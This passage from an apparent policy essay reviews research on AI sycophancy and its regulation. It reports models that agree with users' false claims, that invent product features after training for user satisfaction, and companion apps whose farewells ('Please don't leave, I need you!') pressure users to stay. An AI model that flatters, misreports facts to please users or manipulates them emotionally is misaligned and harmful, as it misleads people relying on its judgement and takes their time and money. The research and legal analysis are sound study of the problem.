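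They then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Optimising against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present before that stage of training, so human ratings were not its only cause.

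A 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues supports this more complicated account. They took questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer and used public reward models to score, for each question, 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

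Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validation in three large sets of human ratings. In the set with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, and the other pairs were equally agreeable. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But the datasets differed when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the closest match to the quarrel. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23 points, while raters recruited in five countries for another project slightly favoured the less validating one. The preference seems to depend a lot on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

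Some developers use AI systems as raters too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 such sets of instructions that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and trained a small model on them. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, but it grew throughout training.

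A chatbot's memory of its user adds to sycophancy after training. When the same researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public. During preference training, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no open examples of such behaviour. Much of the data paired preferred answers from a large model with rejected answers from a much smaller one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. OLMo 3 apparently picked up the difference. Training on that part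 of the data alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. An investigator reading the training data would not have found the problem, but testing the model before and after preference training revealed it.

It is unclear whether sycophancy is declining. Jiang and colleagues found that more capable models switched sides less, but Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. The studies measure different behaviour in different models, so all three findings may be correct.

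### Attempts to reduce sycophancy and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to prioritise accuracy. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models in 390 simulated conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations. The accuracy instruction cut the failure rate from 64% to 7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27% to 3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

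This also made the models colder. In 110 other conversations designed to test warmth, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A longer prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth prevented most of this loss of warmth in the four models tested, but allowed somewhat more sycophancy (25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6 Astra). The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result makes it hard for a company to argue that a model can't be kind without flattering users.

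Changing the training is harder. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example it is about 0.41, which cancels the flattering answer's advantage and restores the even split. But the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The method also requires labels showing which claims are false. Labelers can check the bakery's figures, but they can't label the man's view of his sister in the same way.

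Removing bad examples from the data is no easier. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 training examples with a method that works for other unwanted behaviour, and sycophancy barely changed. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that some kinds of social sycophancy were also hard to reduce through prompting and further training. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that there is no established fix at the training stage yet. They also warn against training on their own test, because a model would learn to satisfy the test's judge instead of becoming more candid.

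A developer can therefore measure sycophancy and reduce it substantially, but probably cannot eliminate it. Developers could comply with a legal rule that required testing and reasonable countermeasures, but not with one that prohibited all flattery.

### The argument that sycophancy deceives

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, treats sycophancy as a form of deception and compares the models to courtiers who flatter to gain influence. An argument for this view need not assume that the model has motives. If the user takes the praise as an assessment, the praise does not track quality, and the maker knows this, then the maker knowingly lets users form a false belief. In the business plan example, the woman believes that the assistant has judged her plan on its merits. That belief would be false even if the bakery had succeeded by luck.

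There is good evidence that many users take a model's praise as an assessment. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the model more. If they had dismissed the praise as politeness, they would have had little reason to trust the model more.

But some users discount it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions among ChatGPT users. Some users tested the chatbot by submitting deliberately bad ideas or comparing its answers with other chatbots' answers. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, knew they were getting affirmation and wanted it. People who discuss sycophancy online are more likely than most to notice it, so the study cannot show how common such awareness is. The context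 probably matters most. The bakery owner asked for an assessment, while the man in the quarrel may have wanted comfort as well as an opinion.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) suggests a stronger version of the argument, because it denies that a language model can make genuine aesthetic judgements. If so, a model's praise for a poem misleads anyone who thinks the model appreciated it, even when the praise is deserved. This argument is weaker for the bakery, because comparing the number of customers the plan needs with the number the street can supply requires arithmetic rather than aesthetic judgement.

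The second premise is too strong. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants for feedback on the same arguments and poems, sometimes adding that the user liked, disliked or had written them. The feedback was more positive when users said they liked the text and more negative when they said they disliked it. This shows that praise depends partly on something other than quality, but quality may still make a difference. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high still tracks the temperature, but it can lead to a bad decision when someone needs to know whether water is frozen. The bakery owner had a question of that kind.

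There is no agreed way to measure the quality of advice on personal conflicts, and the nearest substitute may be other people's judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Forum voters can be mistaken, and they too hear only one side, but they have less reason to please the writer.

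The third premise is true in a general sense. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI itself described the answers of an update it withdrew in April 2025 as "overly supportive but disingenuous", and its published rules already prohibited its models from being sycophantic. However, a developer knows only that its model flatters some users, not that it flattered this woman about this bakery. Similarly, a manufacturer may know that a quarter of its thermometers are faulty without knowing which ones, and few people would excuse it for that reason.

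Knowing about a side effect is different from intending it. A company that is trying to reduce flattery does not intend to cause false beliefs, so it does not deceive under the standard definition. A company that leaves flattery in place because it has found that flattery keeps users subscribed comes much closer to deceiving them. Under a broader definition, deception requires only causing or sustaining a false belief. The first two premises are then enough for the argument to succeed for the business plan, and the maker's knowledge affects how much blame it deserves. Under the standard definition, the argument depends on whether the company's records contain evidence that it intended to cause false beliefs.

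### Lying, bullshit and negligent misstatement

A liar says something he believes to be false in order to deceive. To call the praise for the bakery plan a lie, we would have to show that the model in some sense represented the plan as bad and praised it anyway.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this indifference in language models. It estimates how likely a model considers a statement to be true from the probabilities the model gives to multiple-choice answers, then compares this with what the model tells users. The model is sincere if the two rise and fall together, lying if they move in opposite directions, and indifferent to the truth if they are unrelated.

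They applied this to small Llama models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 12% to 68%. When the model had no information about the feature, the share rose from 21% to 85%. The model's claims became less connected to its own estimates, while the estimates changed much less. This suggests that it had moved towards indifference to the truth, rather than becoming confused about the products or systematically asserting the opposite of what it represented as true. These models are old and small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows that training for satisfaction can separate what a model represents from what it tells people.

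*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that preference training builds in this indifference, because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which depends on whether the answer is true. This is exaggerated, because the raters in Sharma and colleagues' data also rewarded truthfulness. Flattery still seems closer to bullshit than to lying, since a model might call almost any plan "bold and well thought out" if its author seemed to hope for approval.

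In law, negligent misstatement means giving information or advice without reasonable care to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. It requires neither a lie nor indifference to the truth, so an accountant who sincerely misreads a balance sheet can still be liable. For a chatbot, the question would be whether the company took reasonable care to make the chatbot's assessments reliable, so a court would not have to decide what the model believed. The third premise would also be easier to prove, because it would be enough that the company should have known.

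This fits the business plan well, since the woman asked for a review, the assistant had the figures, and she lost a definite sum. It fits the quarrel badly, because "You were right to cut her off" is a moral opinion, which a court would struggle to call a misstatement, and because the man has lost contact with his sister rather than money.

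## What experiments show about harm to users

Whether a chatbot has harmed someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Knox and colleagues count a companion chatbot as harmful if its user ends up worse off than with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. Some experiments compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and others with a neutral one or no chatbot, which explains some of the disagreement between their results.

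Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people ordinarily differ from one another. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Flattery in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues published their study as a preprint in October 2025 and in a longer version in *Science* in March 2026. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice and counted how often the answers explicitly approved of what the person had done or planned to do. Reddit users and professional columnists approved 39% of the time. The average rate for 11 AI models was 48% higher, which probably means 48 percentage points, because the paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human rate. The headline figure of 49% (50% in the preprint) also covers two other sets of questions.

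The researchers then ran randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on a forum, where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each person read an AI reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or criticised it. On a seven-point scale, those who read the approving reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right than those who read the critical one, and 1.45 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The differences were smaller, at 1.04 points for being in the right and 0.49 for willingness to apologise or make amends. These two experiments account for the preprint's 1,604 participants. The *Science* version added an experiment in which 801 people read replies about the forum conflicts, and its results fell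 between those of the other two.

Participants rated the approving answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. When asked to write to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

The main weakness is that the experiment compared praise with blame, so it can't show how much of the difference the praise caused. In the live conversations, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts either, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right, and some who softened may have had nothing to apologise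 for.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This is not a failed replication of Cheng and colleagues' study, because the outcomes measured were different, but it suggests that some of the effect in that study came from the criticism.

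Based on these results, a chatbot that told the man in the quarrel he had behaved badly would probably have made him more willing to ring his sister than one that told him he was right. It is less clear that a chatbot that took no side would have had the same effect.

### Flattery and other decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports more reassuring results from an experiment that included people who got no AI advice. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to someone else, or what the stock market would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

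The ordinary model flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. They should have ended up further apart if the model had pushed them further in the direction they already favoured. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, but did not leave them further apart than having no AI did. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

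This is probably because the advice contained useful information despite its slant. Choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and opposing arguments. People may also learn to discount the flattery, since choices moved closer together among those who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied what happens when a chatbot mostly confirms what users already think. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 learns nothing, because that set fits both rules. When the chatbot showed randomly chosen sets, 29.5% of people found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instruction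 to flatter, only 5.9% did, yet people still became more confident in their answers.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that this can mislead a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone tells a chatbot their hypothesis, and the chatbot picks an example that fits it. The person treats the example as independent evidence and updates their belief in each possible hypothesis using Bayes' rule:

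new probability of a hypothesis ∝ probability of the example if the hypothesis is true × old probability

If people name hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them, the average probability they give each hypothesis stays the same. As a group, they get no closer to the truth, but each person becomes more certain of their own guess because they keep seeing examples that fit it.

The experiment supports this only in part. People who saw examples chosen to confirm their guess found the rule less often (8.4%) than those who saw examples chosen to contradict it (14.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The task was also a five-minute number puzzle, so the result may not apply to something like a business plan.

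The two experiments are compatible. A flattering chatbot can still improve a decision if it tells people something they didn't know, but it is more likely to mislead them if it only repeats their own view. The bakery owner's assistant only repeated her view. If it had praised the plan but also mentioned the shortage of customers, she might have been better off than with no advice.

### Effects over several weeks

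Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the main experiment on repeated use. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose personal topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People would normally rather take personal problems to friends and family than to an AI system. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations, compared with the neutral one. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 points against 5.70. But they didn't spend less time with other people, and they were no less willing to admit they might be wrong.

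These effects are small and based on self-reports. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is reasonable, but three weeks is too short to show whether the effects would grow or fade.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues. The trial found no significant effect of the types of chatbot use it assigned, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both.

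### Manipulative farewells

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a situation almost identical to the goodbye case. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 with each of six popular companion apps, and said goodbye after four exchanges. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, which lowers the average across all six to about 31%.

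The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a manipulative reply or a neutral one. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

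| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average stay after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46* |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
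| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

*The neutral farewell in this experiment was "Okay. That's all for now".

The paper's headline claim is that these farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. This roughly matches the increase in messages, from an average of 0.23 to 3.6 with the most effective tactic. Time spent rose about sixfold.

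Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led people to send more messages in reply to all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative farewell. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. This is good evidence that the farewells worked against what users wanted.

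It is weaker evidence that a farewell could make someone lose an hour, as the man in the goodbye case does. The farewells most like the ones in his case kept people less than half a minute longer than the neutral one. Guilt explained none of the effect, but participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that guilt may require a closer relationship. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" tactic worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. But that tactic relies on curiosity, so the result doesn't show how months of attachment would affect guilt.

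The backlash was strongest against clingy and controlling messages. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement that the company deserved to be sued was 17 for the neutral farewell and 37 for the message using restraint. The "One more thing" message kept people longest but did not make them more likely to want to quit or sue. Fear of losing customers may therefore discourage companies from using the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

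### Political opinions and purchases

There is less evidence that flattery changes political opinions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* describes a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four polarised issues that found no effect from standard models. Models instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes shifted people's attitudes. Batista and Griffiths report that, in this work, brief conversations with sycophantic models made people's views more extreme and more certain.

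In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with GPT-5.4-mini. The chatbot either behaved as it does by default, was made more sycophantic to one of two degrees, or was told to put accuracy before agreement. The version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, although the accuracy-first version was more likely than the default to make them less confident. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

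The voter's chatbot, by contrast, selected facts that went against his initial preference. AI systems can also persuade people to move away from their initial views. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI system lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Such a system can presumably also sway some voters, whether or not it selects facts fairly.

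The shopping agent case is even less like these experiments. None of them involved a chatbot that earned a commission or used a personal insecurity the user had mentioned months earlier. The farewell experiments show that a well-timed emotional message can change what people do next, but staying in a conversation for another minute is a much smaller step than spending $300.

### Whether users notice, and what they prefer

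People often fail to notice flattery. Cheng and colleagues report in their preprint that participants described the approving and critical chatbots as objective about equally often. Stanford University (2026) attributes this partly to the models' wording, since they rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. When one user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model attributed the deception to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

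People notice strong sycophancy when a questionnaire directs their attention to it, but ordinary users have no such prompt. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. Participants in the farewell experiments also rated every manipulative message as more manipulative than the neutral one.

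Distrusting AI may not protect people from its influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A notice that the adviser is an AI system is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, though a notice that it tends to flatter might do more.

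Users seem to like roughly the amount of flattery they already get. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one over a neutral and a challenging one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's study, people rated the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the default, and adding sycophancy to the default did not significantly improve ratings. A company may therefore lose some goodwill by making its chatbot more candid, but it has little to gain by making it flatter users more.

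### Delusions, suicide and dependence

None of these experiments measured how often chatbots cause delusions or suicide. Both outcomes are too rare for studies of this size, and no researcher could ethically try to produce them. Batista and Griffiths call the overconfidence in their experiment "delusion-like", but it concerned a number puzzle and was not a mental illness.

Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported harms that include psychosis, self-harm and emotional dependence, drawing on news coverage, academic research and other public reports. A transcript can show that a chatbot endorsed someone's delusion, and when, but not whether the person would have become just as ill without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming ill may spend more time talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. The press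 also reports the worst cases and rarely covers people whom a chatbot steered towards a doctor.

Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 1.4% of the Reddit discussion they analysed concerned addiction to sycophantic chatbots. They searched posts for keywords, so the figure reflects how often people on Reddit raise the subject, not how many users are addicted.

Company statistics cover more people, but they also don't show how a chatbot affected its users. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users. If its developer found signs of delusion in the conversations of one user in a thousand, that would be about a million people a week. Finding out how many of them the chatbot had made worse, helped or not affected would require comparing them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

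Companies are well placed to make such comparisons because they can release a new version to a random group of users first. Georgetown Law suggests asking them whether they have tested sycophantic versions against less sycophantic ones, and how this affected user growth and subscriptions. Regulators could ask for the same comparison with signs of mental distress as the outcome. No reliable estimate yet exists of how often chatbots cause delusions or suicide, which doesn't mean that they rarely do.

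### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots also help people, which matters for any rule that would restrict them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that they can improve decisions, and De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness. Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied valued affirmation.

It is less clear that flattery itself brings lasting benefits. In the three-week experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than people who talked to a neutral or challenging one, and they felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. But their emotional well-being over the whole period was no better. Support from a friend often makes people feel better understood by others too, but the sycophantic chatbot did not have this effect. Flourish shows that an app can offer companionship without manipulating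 users when they say goodbye.

### Could a regulator use these measurements?

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Such tests could distinguish between products because models differ widely. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, each of the eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google reversed its advice to please the user at most 17.5% of the time, while some open models did so about half the time. Across all the models, the rate was 32% for relationships and 31% for consumer choices, but only 13% for health.

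A test is fair only if different raters reach the same result. Cheng and colleagues used an AI model to rate the answers. When they compared its ratings with people's, it reliably distinguished explicit approval from explicit disapproval, but not implicit approval from neutrality. They therefore excluded the unclear answers from their main results, which for a typical model left only 885 of the 3,027 answers to advice questions. A company could exploit this gap by training its model to help the user carry on without saying "you did the right thing". The model's score would improve, but its effect on users might not change much.

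The test also needs a standard for how much approval is too much. Cheng and colleagues used human answers, mostly from Reddit, which reflect American norms. Meng (2026) responded to the study in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their published reply, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a model only with itself, but their method would miss a model that praises every business plan regardless of what the user hopes to hear.

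A regulator would have to keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly, so that companies couldn't train their models on them. The regulator also couldn't rely on software that looks for sycophancy in individual answers. The best detector that Jiang and colleagues trained scored 70 on average, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and detectors did worse on models they weren't trained on.

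Even an accurate sycophancy score doesn't measure harm to users, though a high score would justify a closer look at a product. The ordinary model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* would have had a high score, yet people made better decisions with it than without it.

Farewells are easier to test, because a regulator could say goodbye to an app 200 times and count the replies that try to keep the user from leaving, without the company's cooperation or a human baseline. The two people who classified the replies for De Freitas and colleagues agreed almost perfectly, with agreement scores between 0.91 and 1 for each app, although both had co-written the study and helped devise the categories. A company could still evade the test by sending the plea as a notification ten minutes later, so the regulator would have to keep monitoring the app after the conversation ended.

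## How to choose between a statute, a lawsuit and a company policy

A regulator that can count an app's manipulative farewell messages still needs a reason to forbid them. People often flatter and manipulate one another without breaking any law, and few would want the state to stop them. Before comparing legal instruments, it helps to ask when such a moral wrong justifies using the law.

### Harms and wrongs

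In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued for what is now called the harm principle, that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In the 1980s the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm more exactly, as setting back someone's interests and wronging them in doing so. Under this definition, a baker who loses customers to a better bakery has not been harmed, because her competitor did not wrong her. Breaking a promise to a friend is not a harm either if the promise turns out not to matter, because the friend's interests are not set back.

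In the business plan case, the owner's interests clearly suffered, so the dispute is about whether the company wronged her. The company can argue that she signed the lease herself, and Feinberg accepted that nobody wrongs an adult by exposing them to a risk they freely agreed to. But a choice is less free when it rests on a false belief or pressure. The owner had asked for an assessment and believed she had received one, so her signature doesn't settle whether the company wronged her.

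Some manipulation leaves people no worse off. *Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) mentions a buyer who ends up enjoying the car that someone manipulated him into buying, and gives two accounts of why manipulation is wrong. On the Kantian account, manipulation is wrong because it takes away people's agency and insults their dignity, which is true even if they like the car. On the welfare account, it is wrong because outsiders usually know less about a person's life than she does, so the choices they make for her tend to be worse. If the choice turns out well, the welfare account gives little reason to object.

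By Feinberg's definition, the happy buyer was wronged but not harmed, so the harm principle doesn't support a law to protect him. It would if all manipulation counted as a setback to people's interest in making up their own minds, but then even a teenager's nagging for a phone would be harmful, and the principle would exclude very little. It seems better to reserve the law for manipulation that tends to make people lose something more, such as money, time or a relationship. Legislators could still forbid a practice without requiring proof of loss in every case, as they do with speeding. The voter's case is still difficult, because he has lost nothing that a court could measure.

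### A right not to be manipulated

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that we should now recognise a moral right not to be manipulated, and that lawmakers should start with a much narrower legal right. He compares the worst manipulation to theft because it takes people's money or time without their real consent.

In the worst cases of manipulation, according to Sunstein's Guardian essay *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), people don't realise that they are committing themselves to terms they would have refused, such as hidden fees or automatic enrolment in a paid programme. He compares the new right to the right to privacy, which the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in 1890 without being clear about what it covered. He wants lawmakers to protect consumers and investors urgently but to be cautious about politics.

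The shopping agent fits this right best of the five cases. The commission was hidden in the terms of service, and the woman would probably feel betrayed if she learned of it. Sunstein regards a justified feeling of betrayal as a common mark of manipulation. The farewells take the man's time but don't commit him to hidden terms. The business plan falls outside the right because the flattery may have been an accident of training, and Sunstein limits manipulation to intentional influence, although his definition doesn't mention intention.

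Critics can object that a right not to be manipulated is too vague and too broad, and Sunstein takes this objection seriously. A general ban on manipulation might cover car advertisements that show attractive couples on their way to parties, and campaign advertisements that set unflattering photographs to frightening music. He thinks the costs of regulating manipulation in general would far exceed the benefits, because manipulation is everywhere and often does little damage. The psychologist Shafir (2015), replying to Sunstein, calls manipulation an unavoidable part of human life. He would regulate only the most egregious and harmful kinds, and he wants well-meaning people to be more willing to manipulate others for good ends.

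Posner (2015), in *The law, economics, and psychology of manipulation*, argues that judges' past decisions already contain a principle against manipulation. A related doctrine, undue influence, lets a court cancel a contract or gift that someone obtained by abusing another person's trust. Judges have managed without an exact definition, but they look back at one transaction between two known people. A chatbot company has to know in advance what it must prevent in millions of conversations, so a list of forbidden practices is much more useful to it than a principle.

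Another objection is that these laws are paternalistic, since adults can decide for themselves whom to believe. Mill thought that individuals understand their own circumstances far better than officials do. Sunstein uses this argument against manipulators, who also replace a person's judgement with their own. The argument is weaker when the manipulator is a company that has months of a customer's private remarks on record. The shopping agent's operator had a great deal of information about the woman but no reason to use it for her benefit.

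A ban on manipulative farewells is hardly paternalistic, because users can still stay up as late as they like. A ban on flattery is harder to defend, because some users know they are getting affirmation and want it. Sunstein accepts that consent can justify manipulation, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any technique that might help him quit. By the same reasoning, the law could require the default mode to be candid but let users switch on an encouraging one.

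### Shavell's theory of liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, as in a lawsuit over the bakery. Under regulation, the state sets a standard beforehand and enforces it whether or not anyone suffers harm, as with a statute against guilt-inducing farewells. Shavell bases the choice between them on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

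Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into a simple model. A company spends an amount *x* on care, such as testing and retraining. This lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the total expected cost:

x + p(x) × h

A company that always paid for the harm it caused would face exactly this cost, so it would choose the right level of care without any instructions. In practice, the company minimises

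x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where *q* is the probability that someone sues, *y* is the value of the company's assets, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. If *q* is less than 1, or the company's assets are worth less than the harm, it spends too little on care.

A regulator doesn't know how much harm each company's product could do, so in the model it sets one standard for everyone, based on the average. Companies with safer products then have to spend too much on safety, and companies with more dangerous products can spend too little.

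### Who knows more about the risk

Chatbot companies have their users' conversations and the results of their own experiments, so they usually know more than a regulator about the risks of their products. Curl and Rozenshtein note that platforms often have sole control of the behavioural data that outsiders would need to assess psychological harm. This favours liability, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to act on what it knows.

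Sometimes the regulator understands a risk better than the company does. A small firm that builds a companion app on another developer's model may know nothing about how that model flatters people. Shavell extends his economic model to risks that the regulator understands and the companies don't. If companies underestimate a risk, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm they cause. A regulator can correct this by setting a standard based on what it knows.

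Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that both can lead companies to take proper care, but only strict liability also gives them a reason to limit how much they engage in a risky activity. If a companion app remains somewhat harmful to heavy users even after its owner takes all reasonable precautions, the owner pays nothing for that harm under negligence, so negligence gives it no reason to discourage heavy use.

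### Whether the company can pay

A large developer can afford $10 million in damages for a death, but a start-up with assets of $1 million can lose only that $1 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the start-up too little reason to be careful, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance and minimum assets. The most promising for AI may be to make a larger company liable for a smaller one, as employers are liable for their employees. A developer that could be liable for a start-up's companion app would have reason to demand tests or refuse to supply the model. But more companies would end up in court, and developers would have to spend money checking their customers.

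### Whether anyone would sue

A system that relies on individual lawsuits can miss a large loss when it is spread across many people. Suppose a shopping agent's sales tactics cost ten million users $20 each. The total loss is $200 million, but none of these users will sue alone, because a lawyer would cost far more than $20. Now suppose a chatbot causes one death, for which a court would award $10 million. That is a twentieth of the shoppers' total loss, yet the family will very probably sue.

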